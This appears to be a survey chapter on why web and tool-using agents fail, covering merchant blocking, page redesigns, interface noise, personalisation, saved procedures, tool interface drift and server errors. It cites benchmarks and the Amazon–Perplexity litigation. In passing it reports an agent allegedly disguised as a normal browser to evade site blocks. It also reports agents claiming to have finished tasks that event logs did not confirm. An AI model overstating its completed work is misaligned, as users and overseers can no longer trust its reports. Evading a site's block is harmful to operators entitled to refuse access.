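When an agent fails on a live website, the score usually doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or the site made the task impossible. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues try to separate the two with a merchant-side benchmark, which compares websites instead of agents, keeping the task and collection method the same. It tests whether an agent can get in, whether the merchant's pages contain enough information to decide on a purchase, and whether there would later be proof of what the agent agreed to.

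The researchers tried the full assessment on the websites of an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service. The first three refused both self-identifying programs at the pages with the offers. The researchers then visited those three sites in a person's ordinary browser, which an AI assistant operated while the person approved each step, and all three let the assistant in. These visits also differed in other ways, including having a person present, so the result doesn't prove that the sites refused the programs because they identified themselves.

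Even after getting into a site, an agent could lack the information it needed to decide on a purchase. The resort listed a nightly rate with no information about tax, so no agent could confirm that the stay was within budget. One of the airline's policy pages allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours without penalty, while another listed part of the fare as non-refundable. In a larger check of 330 merchants, the simple client found enough information to work out the full price at only 18. The true number is probably higher, because the rules used to judge the pages were unreliable and often failed merchants for omitting terms that were on the page. When an AI model audited 192 of the rules' verdicts, its own verdicts matched only 62% of them.

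The scoring method is useful even if these particular results are shaky. Let $P$ be the weighted share of checks that a site passes and $F$ the share that it fails. The rest are unknown, usually because the site blocked the relevant page. The observed score is

$$S = \frac{100\,P}{P + F},$$

and the benchmark always reports it with the lowest and highest scores the site could have received, $100P$ and $100(1 - F)$. The hotel (seen by the self-identifying programs) and the subscription service (seen by the headless browser) both scored 50. But the programs could settle only 15% of the checks at the hotel, so its range was 7.5 to 92.5. The browser settled 90% at the subscription service, which gave a range of 45 to 55.

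Agent benchmarks could use the same method. Suppose an agent is given 100 live tasks, completes 48, fails 32 and cannot start 20 because the websites block it. Its success rate is 48% overall and 60% on the 80 tasks it could start. If no site had blocked it, its overall rate would have been between 48% and 68%.

The merchant-side benchmark is still a pilot. Each of the four full assessments is based on a single visit, and the same AI assistant that helped write the scoring rules also judged the results. The researchers work for Evolutionairy AI, which has a commercial partner that runs a shopping agent, so they have a stake in the results.

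### Ways to give agents access

The simplest remedy is to hand control to the user. From its launch in January 2025, OpenAI's Operator asked users to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and OpenAI said that it did not record what they typed while in control. This keeps the password away from the model and provides a real person where the website requires one. The drawback is that someone has to be there. One interruption is fine when ordering groceries, but a person who must log in 11 times in six hours has not really delegated the task. Testers who allow takeovers should count them, since otherwise an agent that asks for help at every step looks as good as one that works alone.

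Users can also give the agent stored credentials so that it can log in when they are away. Meta says its assistant Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and can use them without seeing them (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). This protects the password from the model, but the agent can still do anything the account allows. It is safer for the user to log in on the website and approve a separate token for the agent, which might let it read bookings but not make payments. The user can later cancel the token without changing the password, and the agent can often renew it without a new login. However, this only works if the website supports such tokens, and a token that can make purchases is valuable to a thief.

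Signed identification addresses a different problem, which is that any program can claim to be a particular company's agent. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, the agent's operator attaches a cryptographic signature to each request and publishes a key that websites can use to check it. A website can then admit agents it trusts without also admitting impostors. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues used no signature in their census, and suggest repeating it with one to see how many of the refusals would disappear. But a signature shows only who runs the agent, not whether the user approved a purchase, and a website can also use it to block an agent more reliably.

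The most dependable route is an official API for functions such as search and checkout. The agent doesn't have to get through pages designed for people, and the site can set its own limits on what agents may do. Few merchants offer one so far. In the census, 28 of 429 sites (6.5%) published a profile for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, and 21 of those appeared to use the same hosted shop platform. An API may also cover only some of what the website can do, and a company that doesn't want agents has no reason to build one.

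### Why websites turn agents away

Website operators have good reason to suspect automated logins. Criminals use programs to try stolen passwords on many accounts, and Ousat and colleagues cite a Verizon report in which such attempts made up 19% of daily logins in the records it examined. A legitimate agent logging in to a customer's account can look much the same to the website.

According to Constantin, Amazon claims that the Muse agent doesn't identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and collects account data. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. It argues that any service that makes purchases from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to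 remove Amazon from the agent.

Signed identification and limited tokens could resolve the security objections to agents, but not the commercial one. A shop that earns money from advertising and recommendations loses some of that income when an agent does the browsing, even if the agent behaves safely. The shop has a legitimate interest in protecting its income, but that interest differs from the customer's, and a large shop could use the same argument to keep out competitors' agents.

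Since November 2025, Amazon has been fighting a similar case against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent. The agent works in the user's own Amazon account. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that the agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Amazon says that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. In The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity argues that people have a right to choose whatever AI they want, and that Amazon objects because agents don't look at its advertising.

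Amazon first relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to help Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in that case that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon.

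The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning that when a user gives Comet a task on Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice". On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place.

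The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit agents, and the block on Muse came almost seven weeks later. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity in September, which Constantin describes as leaning on contract law. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That claim may avoid the problem that defeated the injunction, because the employees were not customers shopping for themselves. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity's agent may shop on Amazon.

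## Websites whose pages change

To use a website, an agent has to find the right buttons, links and form fields. Websites often rearrange these without notice, whereas API providers usually announce changes that would break other people's programs. How badly a rearrangement disrupts an agent depends on how the agent finds things on the page and whether it reads the page afresh or replays steps saved from an earlier visit.

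### How an agent finds a button

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) shows an old Wikipedia home page in four forms that web agents can receive. One link reads `<a bid="7" href="/" visible="">HomePage</a>` in the page's HTML and `[7] link 'HomePage', clickable, visible` in the accessibility tree. The harness adds the number 7 so that the agent can reply with an instruction to click element 7. A plain screenshot has no such numbers, so agents built for screenshots usually reply with the coordinates of a point in the image. In a marked screenshot, the harness draws a number on each clickable element.

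| What the agent uses | How it identifies a button | Changes that cause trouble | Changes that matter less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page code | An ID, a class name or a place in the code | Developers rename or restructure the code | New colours, sizes and positions on screen |
| Accessibility tree | A role and a label, such as a button called "History" | A new label, or an icon with no label | A new layout with the same labels |
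| Screenshot | Coordinates | The button moves, or something covers it | Changes to the code that don't affect the look |
| Marked screenshot | A number drawn on the picture | Crowded pages where the numbers overlap | Small moves |

These weaknesses matter most to an agent that relies on a saved description of the button. A script that searches for "My trips" will find nothing if the label has changed to "Trip details", but a model that reads the current page can often work out that one has replaced the other.

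Page changes also differ in who sees them and how long they last:

- A redesign is permanent and eventually reaches everyone. Trying again doesn't help, but an agent that learns the new layout can use it from then on.
- In an A/B test, the site shows different versions to randomly chosen visitors to see which works better. It often remembers the choice in a cookie, so an agent that starts every run with an empty browser profile may get a different version each time. A saved procedure can then fail on Tuesday and work on Wednesday.
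- Personal and regional variants depend on the account or location. A developer who tests an agent only on their own account won't see what other users see.
- A temporary interruption, such as a pop-up or a slow-loading panel, leaves the page underneath unchanged. The agent only has to close it or wait.

### TimeWarp: the same sites in six designs

On a live website, the content usually changes along with the design, so it's difficult to tell which change made an agent fail. Ishmam and Marino avoided this by building an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interchangeable designs. Five imitate designs from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is a minimal design for comparison. The articles, products and 231 goals stay the same across all six, which gives 1,386 tasks. The oldest encyclopaedia design has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents for long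 articles. The most recent news design hides the search box behind an icon, and the most recent shop design shows pop-up advertisements.

The number of elements an agent can click or fill in on an average shop page varies eightfold across designs, from 4.4 to 34.7, but the low figure comes from the minimal design. Among the five historical designs, the range is only 21 to 35. The encyclopaedia changes least, with accessibility trees that differ in length by at most about 13%.

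The agents ran on small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives success rates for two of them, each measured on 103 test goals with three runs per goal. Both Qwen-3 4B columns use the accessibility tree.

| Design | Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshot | Qwen-3 4B, untrained | Qwen-3 4B, trained on all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
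| About 2000 | 27.8% | 20.7% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 39.8% |
| 2002–2005 | 23.3% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 18.4% | 35.6% |
| 2003–2010 | 22.6% | 24.6% | 7.8% | 19.4% | 40.8% |
| Mid-2010s | 24.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 20.7% | 36.6% |
| 2023–2025 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 14.2% | 18.8% | 34.9% |
| Minimal | 27.2% | 23.9% | 21.0% | 23.0% | 38.5% |

People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every design, so the old pages were usable. With marked screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B was about eight times as successful on the mid-2010s design as on the oldest one. Its scores varied much less when it read text. Even if the design made no difference, the best and worst of six scores like these would differ by about six points by chance, so most of the ranges in the text columns are weak evidence by themselves. But the 2023–2025 design was the worst or second-worst in nine of the ten untrained combinations of model and text format (leaving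 out Llama-3.1 8B, which almost always failed), so modern pages probably do cause text-reading agents some extra trouble.

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents using visual observations are more vulnerable to page changes. The results for the two Qwen vision models support this, but the third vision model, Gemma-3 12B, varied almost as much with page code (7.2 points) as with marked screenshots (7.4). The benchmark also can't measure how well agents work from plain screenshots, because its click and typing actions require an element number, which a plain screenshot lacks. Commercial agents that click on coordinates may behave quite differently.

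No frontier model took the test without help. GPT-5 completed 757 of the 768 training tasks, but it was given the desired answer and a plan that a person had checked.

Those runs served as training data. People corrected the plan for each goal using just one design, and GPT-5 carried it out in all six. The small models then learned to imitate GPT-5's reasoning, plans, notes and actions. Qwen-3 4B's overall score rose from 20.4% to 37.7%, and Llama-3.1 8B's rose from 0.7% to 27.0%. The score of the "thinking" version of Qwen-3 4B, which reasons at length before acting, fell slightly, from 28.8% to 27.4%.

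Training on a single design could make a model worse at another. After training on only the oldest design, Qwen-3 4B scored 23.0% on that design, barely above its untrained score, and its success rate on the 2023–2025 design fell from 18.8% to 9.7%. Training on the five historical designs raised its success rate on the minimal design, which it had not seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. Some of that gain may come from having about five times as many examples, not from their variety. Models trained on the minimal design and then on the oldest one got worse at the minimal design, so retraining on each new design is not a complete solution.

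### Changing one control at a time

A redesign changes many things at once, so a lower score doesn't show which change was responsible. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) introduces six Russian-language practice sites on which a tester can replace a single control without changing the instruction or the conditions for success. A/B tests change live pages in a similar way.

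In one example, an agent has to choose 4 October 2026 for a train journey. One version of the page has a pop-up calendar, where the agent clicks the day. The other has a date field, where the agent has to type the date as numbers in the order the field expects. If it swaps the day and month, it will search for trains on 10 April.

The practice site records an event whenever someone selects a date, adds an item to a basket or takes another meaningful step. All versions of a control produce the same event, so the same check works for each of them. The 152 tasks consist of 65 originals and 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one control. For an agent $h$ and a control $w$, Emelyanov and colleagues define the sensitivity gap as

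$$\Delta_{h,w} = \text{EMS}_h(D_w) - \text{EMS}_h(V_w),$$

where EMS is the success rate, $D_w$ is the set of original tasks and $V_w$ is the set of variants that change that control. If an agent completes 70% of the originals and 50% of the variants, the gap is 20 points. Some originals have more variants than others, however, so it would be safer to compare each variant with its own original and then average the differences.

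The published leaderboard combines originals and variants in one score, so nobody can yet use it to tell how much a date picker affects the results. As in ClawBench, the agents' own reports were unreliable. One combination of model and harness reported finishing all 152 tasks, but only 59% of them could be confirmed from the event log.

### Pop-ups and other interruptions

An agent that uses screenshots can see when a pop-up covers a button. The page code may still list the button unchanged, so an agent that reads only the code may keep trying to click it.

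*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and mobile tasks, with and without 42 kinds of interface noise. The noise falls into four groups: visual (such as an overlay or a larger font), temporal (such as a delay or an incoming call), behavioural (controls that respond unexpectedly) and logical (misleading or contradictory labels). Six agents used GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's computer-use agent used Claude Opus 4.8, so outdated models probably don't explain the results.

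Each agent attempted each compatible task three times on the clean page and three times on the noisy one. A task counted as complete if any of the three attempts succeeded. All seven agents scored lower on the noisy pages, by 13.8% to 78.6% of their clean scores.

Noise could reduce success more for a user who gets one attempt than for a user who gets three. Suppose it halves an agent's chance of success on a single attempt, from 60% to 30%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds falls from 94% to 66%, a relative fall of only 30%.

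However, some of the failed runs might have succeeded with a higher step limit. Each run could last at most 10 steps, and closing two pop-ups used two of them.

Noise also changed the steps agents took when they succeeded. Wu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the clean run into the noisy one, then divided by the number of steps in the clean run. The average was 0.81 even when both runs completed the task. Two clean runs of the same agent can also take different routes, so noise didn't cause all of this difference.

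### Pages that differ between users

An agent can close a pop-up and return to the page it expected, but personalized content is there on every visit. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled mobile apps with content suited to different user profiles but kept each app's structure the same. They then gave six agents the same kinds of tasks in each user's version.

The agents completed 47.5–53.7% of the tasks on average, but only 16.7–25.8% of tasks succeeded for every user. Success rates for the best-served and worst-served users differed by at most 9.3 percentage points. Personal content only partly explains the low figures for success with every user, because an agent that fails at random will also miss tasks for some users and not others.

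The researchers also scored the intermediate steps of each task. Success was 7 to 15 points lower on screens with personal content than on screens that looked the same for everyone, and agents often chose the wrong item from the user's content. The lower success may partly be because choosing one post from a long list is harder than pressing a menu button that every user sees, even when the list never changes.

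Agents make similar mistakes in recordings of real phone use. When a user asked for the delivery status of an order, an agent tapped the shop's name instead of "Track package". In another case, the user wanted to read new group chat messages, but the agent opened "Discover group chats" although the unread conversation was on the screen.

An average success rate can hide this problem. When Park and colleagues trained one model on examples of successful behaviour, its average success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for every user fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. They then used reinforcement learning that compared the model's results across different users' apps and rewarded success on the personal screens. This raised the average success rate to 64.5% and the share of tasks completed for every user to 27.5%, for users who had not appeared in training.

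### Finding the commit history in GitLab

All the agents above read the current page before acting. Many developers also let agents save procedures that worked and reuse them instead of solving the same task again. These procedures can be scripts or written notes, and either can become outdated when the page changes.

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) gives an example from GitLab, the code-hosting software used in WebArena. Version 15.7 has no history button, so an agent asked for a project's history of commits (saved changes) has to click a link in the project summary that says "48 Commits". A saved script could find this link by its class names, `nav-link` and `stat-link`, or by its text. The text is a poor choice even without a redesign, because the number changes with every new commit.

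Version 16.11 has a "History" button in the project's toolbar. Its class names and text differ from the old link's, so a script written to find that link won't find the button. In version 18.9, the button is in another position, which would break a procedure that clicks on saved coordinates. Its code now also includes the identifier `last-commit-history`, which makes it easier for scripts to find because the identifier doesn't depend on the layout or styling. The project, its commits and the user's request are the same in each version.

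SKILL.nb, a system for saving procedures, is designed to handle such changes by storing each step in up to three forms: code, written instructions and the purpose of the step. It also stores checks to run before and after each step. For the commit history, the code might click the old link, and the check afterwards might look for a list of commits. If the code fails, the agent follows the written instructions, and if those fail too, it works from the purpose, "open the commit history". If a step's code keeps needing repairs, the system goes back to the written instructions for that step.

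To test this, El Hattami and colleagues used GitLab's official upgrade procedure to move 180 tasks from version 15.7 to the two newer versions. They compared SKILL.nb with two systems that save experience as text for the model to read, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. Each system ran on the newer versions once with an empty memory and once with its memory from version 15.7. All three systems used GPT-5.3 Codex.

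| System | 16.11, empty memory | 16.11, old memory | 18.9, empty memory | 18.9, old memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.3% | 33.9% | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 51.7% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.7% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The two text-based systems did 11 to 14 points worse with old memories than when they started with none. The old memories often contained element numbers or instructions that depended on the former layout. All three systems did better on the newer versions with an empty memory than they had on version 15.7, so the newer versions were not harder in themselves.

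The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from old notes. A system that started with an empty memory could learn from the new version as it worked through the tasks. For systems with old notes, the researchers restored the old memory before every task and discarded anything learned since. That makes it more impressive that SKILL.nb lost almost nothing, although its developers ran these tests themselves, on a single application.

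Saved procedures can also fail when the site hasn't changed. The researchers repeated tasks that each system had already solved, with reworded instructions and varied starting pages. SKILL.nb succeeded in all three repeats for 91.7% of those tasks, compared with 76.2% for ReasoningBank and 71.6% for Agent Workflow Memory.

### Reading the page again or replaying saved steps

An agent that reads every page afresh adds expense and delay at each step. In TimeWarp, the accessibility tree of an average encyclopaedia page takes up 22,000 to 25,000 tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Ten steps on such pages would use well over 200,000 tokens, and the user would have to wait for ten model replies. A script can repeat the same clicks in seconds without using a model, but it may fail if someone renames a button.

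Suppose a fresh run costs $R$, a replay with its checks costs $S$, and it costs $B$ to create or repair the procedure, which then lasts for $N$ runs. In a share $d$ of runs, the agent finds an unfamiliar page and has to read everything afresh after all. The average cost per run is then

$$C = S + dR + \frac{B}{N}.$$

In an invented example, $R$ is 200,000 tokens, $S$ is 10,000 and $B$ is 600,000. If a procedure lasts 30 runs and 20% of runs meet an unfamiliar page, the average run uses $10{,}000 + 40{,}000 + 20{,}000 = 70{,}000$ tokens, about a third of what reading afresh uses. If the site changes so often that the procedure lasts only three runs, the average is 250,000 tokens, and saving the procedure uses more tokens than it saves. The same formula works for time.

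Reading the page afresh is the obvious choice for a task the user will do only once. For a frequent task on a stable site, it makes sense to replay saved steps and read the page afresh only when a check fails. El Hattami and colleagues found some support for combining code with written instructions. On 258 hard tasks, SKILL.nb completed 38.4% with both, 33.3% with written instructions only and 31.0% with code only, although differences of this size could be due to chance.

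The calculation assumes that the agent notices when a page has changed. Suppose an airline's redesign puts "Buy now" where "Hold this fare" used to be. An agent that replays a click at the old coordinates will buy the ticket, and a check after the click comes too late. Before any click that spends money, the agent should read the button's label on the current page, even if it replays everything else.

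## Tools and APIs whose interfaces change

An agent that uses an API relies on a tool description, a short text that gives the tool's name, its purpose, and the arguments it accepts, including their types and whether each is required. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools, the harness requests a server's tool descriptions and passes them to the model. The model replies with a tool's name and arguments, which the harness sends to the server. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, point out that an ordinary call doesn't identify which version of the description the model read or which version of the software will carry out the call.

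### Where an agent's knowledge of a tool comes from

The API may also appear in the model's training data, and the agent may have saved notes on earlier calls that worked. These sources can conflict because of interface drift, which for an API means changes over time to its names, parameters or behaviour.

For example, the code-hosting company GitHub runs an MCP server with a tool called `create_repository`, which has an optional setting, `private`. Until June 2026, leaving out `private` created a public repository, and the tool's description didn't mention a default. The newer description lists private as the default. A model trained on older code may therefore still expect a public repository, and the agent's notes depend on which version it used last.

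The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that saved notes on tool use become invalid when an API changes, and that few systems track which version the notes apply to.

### Rejected calls, altered outputs and different effects

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collects successive versions of 515 MCP servers and lists 18 patterns of change, from rewording a description to replacing a tool. The effect on an agent depends mainly on how the changed server handles calls that used to work.

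- The server may reject the call. GitHub (2025) merged several tools for reviewing proposed code changes into one, so an agent that uses an old tool name should get an error. But the error may not show what to do next. In an earlier announcement, GitHub (2025) explained that a missing tool might have become part of another tool or just left the default set.
- The server may accept the call but return a different output. GitHub (2026) changed its tools for assigning work to a coding agent so that they immediately return a job ID or a link. A model that reads the reply can probably cope, but a saved script may look for the wrong field.
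- The server may accept the call and do something different, as `create_repository` does. Both versions report success, so the agent has to check the new repository's visibility to notice the difference.

### A private repository that becomes public

Suppose a user wants a private repository called project-x. The agent reads the description from version 1.4 of GitHub's server, sees that private is the default, and sends only the name. Version 1.4 creates a private repository, but version 1.3 would create a public one from the same request.

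GitHub (2026) published version 1.4.0 on 17 June 2026. In *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed the new default because automated workflows could otherwise expose source code and commit history by accident. The new default is safer, but it creates a risk while both versions are in use. Large services run several copies of a server and often update them one at a time. An operator can also roll back to the old version while a call is waiting for the user's approval.

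Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. Whenever a call based on the new description reached an old copy, it asked for a public repository. (The researchers recorded the requests locally and created no real repositories.)

If a share $q$ of the copies is old, and the load balancer picks a copy at random for the description and again for the call, the chance of this mismatch is

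$$q(1-q).$$

The chance is highest halfway through an update, at 25%. Suppose an agent then has to create five private repositories and rereads the description before creating each one. It leaves out the setting if the description lists private as the default, and otherwise asks for a private repository explicitly. The chance that it makes at least one repository public is $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$. Keeping each session on the same copy prevents the mismatch.

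The same request to create a cloud resource enables public network access by default on beta.31 of Microsoft's Azure server but disables it on beta.32.

### Changes behind an identical description

Comparing the two descriptions of `create_repository` would reveal the new default, but Kim and Kang also found changes that such a comparison would miss. Two versions of a widely available Git server had the same description for the relevant tool, but the older one incorrectly parsed an argument as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the argument. An older version of DBHub, which connects agents to databases, let a command change the database in read-only mode, and a later version blocked the same command. Both updates fixed a flaw, but an operator who returned to the older version would bring the flaw back without any change in the description.

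A tool's behavior can also change while its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated recorded calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days and found that seven tools behaved differently, although every server's recorded version was unchanged. Not all seven changes were faults, because at least one of the tools reported current conditions, which are expected to change.

### Function calling with altered descriptions

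In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) measured how often altered tool descriptions lead to bad calls. They used 300 conversations from the DICE-Bench benchmark and 200 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), all with known correct calls. They added out-of-date examples to the descriptions, renamed parameters and offered extra tools that resembled the right one. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

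The changes caused the model to fail 22 DICE-Bench tasks and 45 BFCL tasks that it had previously got right. In 65 of these 67 cases, a simple program could detect that the call was invalid or incomplete. The program did not flag 33 of the model's 169 wrong calls overall, a total that includes calls on tasks the model had failed before the changes.

The tools' behaviour never changed in the experiment, so it included no case like `create_repository`, where a correct call has a different effect. Interface drift may therefore be harder to detect than these results suggest.

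Returning the specific errors to the model and letting it try again raised its success rate from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-Bench and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. Repeating the request without the errors raised the rates to only 72.7% and 61.0%, so most of the improvement came from the error information. The method was much less useful for Llama-4-Scout, which often left out the tool's name. For that model, it recovered only one of the 11 BFCL tasks that the changes had broken.

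On DICE-Bench, an extra tool lowered Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for changed descriptions and 0.7 for changed parameters. The two smaller drops could easily be noise. But each DICE-Bench task originally offered only one tool, so the extra one meant the model had to choose between tools for the first time. Adding a tool to a list of 40 might matter much less. Stronger models may also be less affected, as GPT-4o mini lost only 2.5 points on BFCL with all the changes combined.

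### Code that runs but gives the wrong result

Agents also repair programs after an API or programming language changes, and a bad repair may run without an error. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Accepted but Wrong*, using 73 tasks based on documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the database SQLite. In one example, a newer Python version prints "3" where the old one printed "Priority.HIGH". In another, Python's `sum()` function becomes more accurate, so its results no longer match totals stored in a ledger.

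The model had to repair the old program so that it still met the same requirement. A release check then ran the repair on a few inputs and accepted or blocked it. Hidden tests showed whether the repair was correct. In the main experiment, the models chose from prewritten pieces of code, so the researchers could also run every possible repair through the check.

With only typical inputs, the check accepted 41.0% of all possible wrong repairs. It accepted 57.1% for changes that produce an incorrect result without an error message and 29.7% for changes that produce an error message. Adding one input, based on the release note and chosen to trigger the documented change, reduced the overall rate to 6.5%. The check blocked 1.0% of correct repairs with or without this input. The 41.0% figure depends on which wrong repairs are available, and fell to 27.8% when the researchers offered a larger selection.

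In a later experiment, three of the models wrote whole programs. The table shows the number of wrong repairs released in the main experiment and the share of wrong whole programs that passed the check. The share includes only programs that ran without errors on typical inputs.

| Model | Wrong repairs released in 456 attempts, typical inputs | With release-note input | Wrong whole programs passing, typical inputs | With release-note input |
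| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 7 | 71.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 24 | Not tested | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 8 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 49 | 7 | 65.3% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.6-luna made the fewest mistakes, but its mistakes in whole programs were the hardest to catch. That result is based on only 23 wrong programs, so the percentages are rough.

The models also had to predict the correct outputs for their own test inputs. Checking programs against these predictions would have rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. Chen and colleagues recommend running the old program on the old version to get the expected outputs. This works when the repair should preserve the old results, but not when the requirement has also changed.

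### When the documentation contradicts the model's training

A model may not follow new documentation even when given it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes made to Python libraries in versions released after December 2023. They asked 11 models with earlier training cutoffs to write an example using each new, changed or replacement function.

When the models received only a short description of the change, 74.6% of their answers tried to follow it, and 42.6% of those ran. Full documentation raised these figures to 92.9% and 66.4%, so about 62% of all answers followed the change and ran. Asking the models to reason first and check their work raised the share of attempts that ran to about 74%. With documentation alone, functions whose name, parameters or return type had changed were the hardest, perhaps because the models kept using the old arguments.

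Even with documentation and self-checking, 195 of 2,970 answers ignored the change. An automatic judge found that about 56 of these used the old API, either alone or mixed with the new one. The true number may be higher, since in one answer counted as an omission, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values` function but called the older `unique`.

Among the answers that tried to follow the change but didn't run, nearly half failed for unrelated reasons, such as syntax errors. The study doesn't compare these results with results for unchanged functions, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from outdated knowledge rather than weak programming. The models' knowledge ends in 2023, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models.

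### What each remedy misses

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinning a version | All three kinds of change, in software the user controls | Changes to hosted services or behind the same version number |
| Re-reading descriptions | Renamed tools, new parameters and documented defaults | Changes behind an identical description, or after the agent reads it |
| Contract tests | Rejected calls, altered outputs and different effects that the tests cover | Untested inputs and changes after the test |
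| Explicit arguments | Different effects caused by a changed default | Renamed parameters, altered outputs and settings the server ignores |

Pinning means using one exact release until someone approves another. It works well for software on the user's own machines, although it can also preserve a flaw, such as the one in the older Git server. With a hosted service, the provider decides when to update. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) advises providers to raise the major version number when a change breaks existing calls and to keep the old interface available for a while, but this only helps if providers do it consistently.

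Re-reading a tool's description catches many visible changes, but the server can still change the tool before the call runs. In one of Kim and Kang's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol prepared a call that relied on the default recipient. While the call waited for permission, the server changed the default and announced that its tools had changed. The software still sent the original call, and all 12 delayed calls used the new default. Telling the model to re-read descriptions may not help, because in eight trials this never made the software request a new list of tools.

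A contract test sends a known request and checks the properties that the agent relies on. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) argues that a change matters only if it breaks one of those properties. Testing only for such breaks avoids false alarms when, for example, a price changes. But the tests need enough suitable inputs. In *ProbeID*, a check based on repeated calls caught only three of seven changes, and three of the four it missed had one recorded call for comparison. To test `create_repository` properly, a developer would also have to create a repository in a test account and check who can see it.

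An explicit `private: true` produces a private repository in both versions of GitHub's server. Agents should therefore set any argument that affects privacy, spending or deletion, even when the default looks right. Setting an argument doesn't help if the server ignores it, as older Azure versions do with the network option.

Kim and Kang's system records which version of a tool the model relied on and lets another version carry out the call only if the effects stay within what the user approved. They tested it with six calls formed under version 1.4 of GitHub's server, after which only version 1.3 was available. The system completed the three calls that explicitly asked for a private repository and blocked the three that relied on the default. Strict pinning would have stopped all six. However, someone has to analyse each tool's source code in advance, and users of hosted services often can't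 see that code.

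## Timeouts, rate limits and server errors

A correct call to an up-to-date tool can still fail because the service is slow, overloaded or broken. In the flight example, the seat map hung and then showed a server error. This was an explicit error, meaning that a message, a missing reply or a visibly broken page showed that something had gone wrong. After such an error, the agent has to decide whether to wait, repeat the request, try another route, or stop and tell the user.

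### What the common errors mean

Websites and APIs answer each request with a three-digit status code. Codes that start with 4 generally indicate a problem with the request, and codes that start with 5 generally indicate a problem on the server.

| Error | Usual meaning | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout (no reply, or code 408 or 504) | The answer took too long | Wait and retry if the request only reads data; otherwise check first whether it went through |
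| 429 | The client has sent too many requests | Wait for the time stated in the reply, then send requests more slowly |
| 500 | The server's program failed | Retry a few times, then try another route or report the problem |
| 503 | The service is overloaded or down | Retry with longer and longer waits, then try another route |
| Partly loaded page | Scripts, images or data are missing | Wait or reload before clicking anything |
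| 400 or 422 | The request contains a mistake | Correct the request |
| 401 or 403 | The client lacks permission | Stop and tell the user |

Repeating the same request gets an agent past a transient fault but not a permanent one. The status code suggests which kind of fault occurred but doesn't confirm it. For example, a 500 error can come from a brief crash or from a bug that the same request triggers every time.

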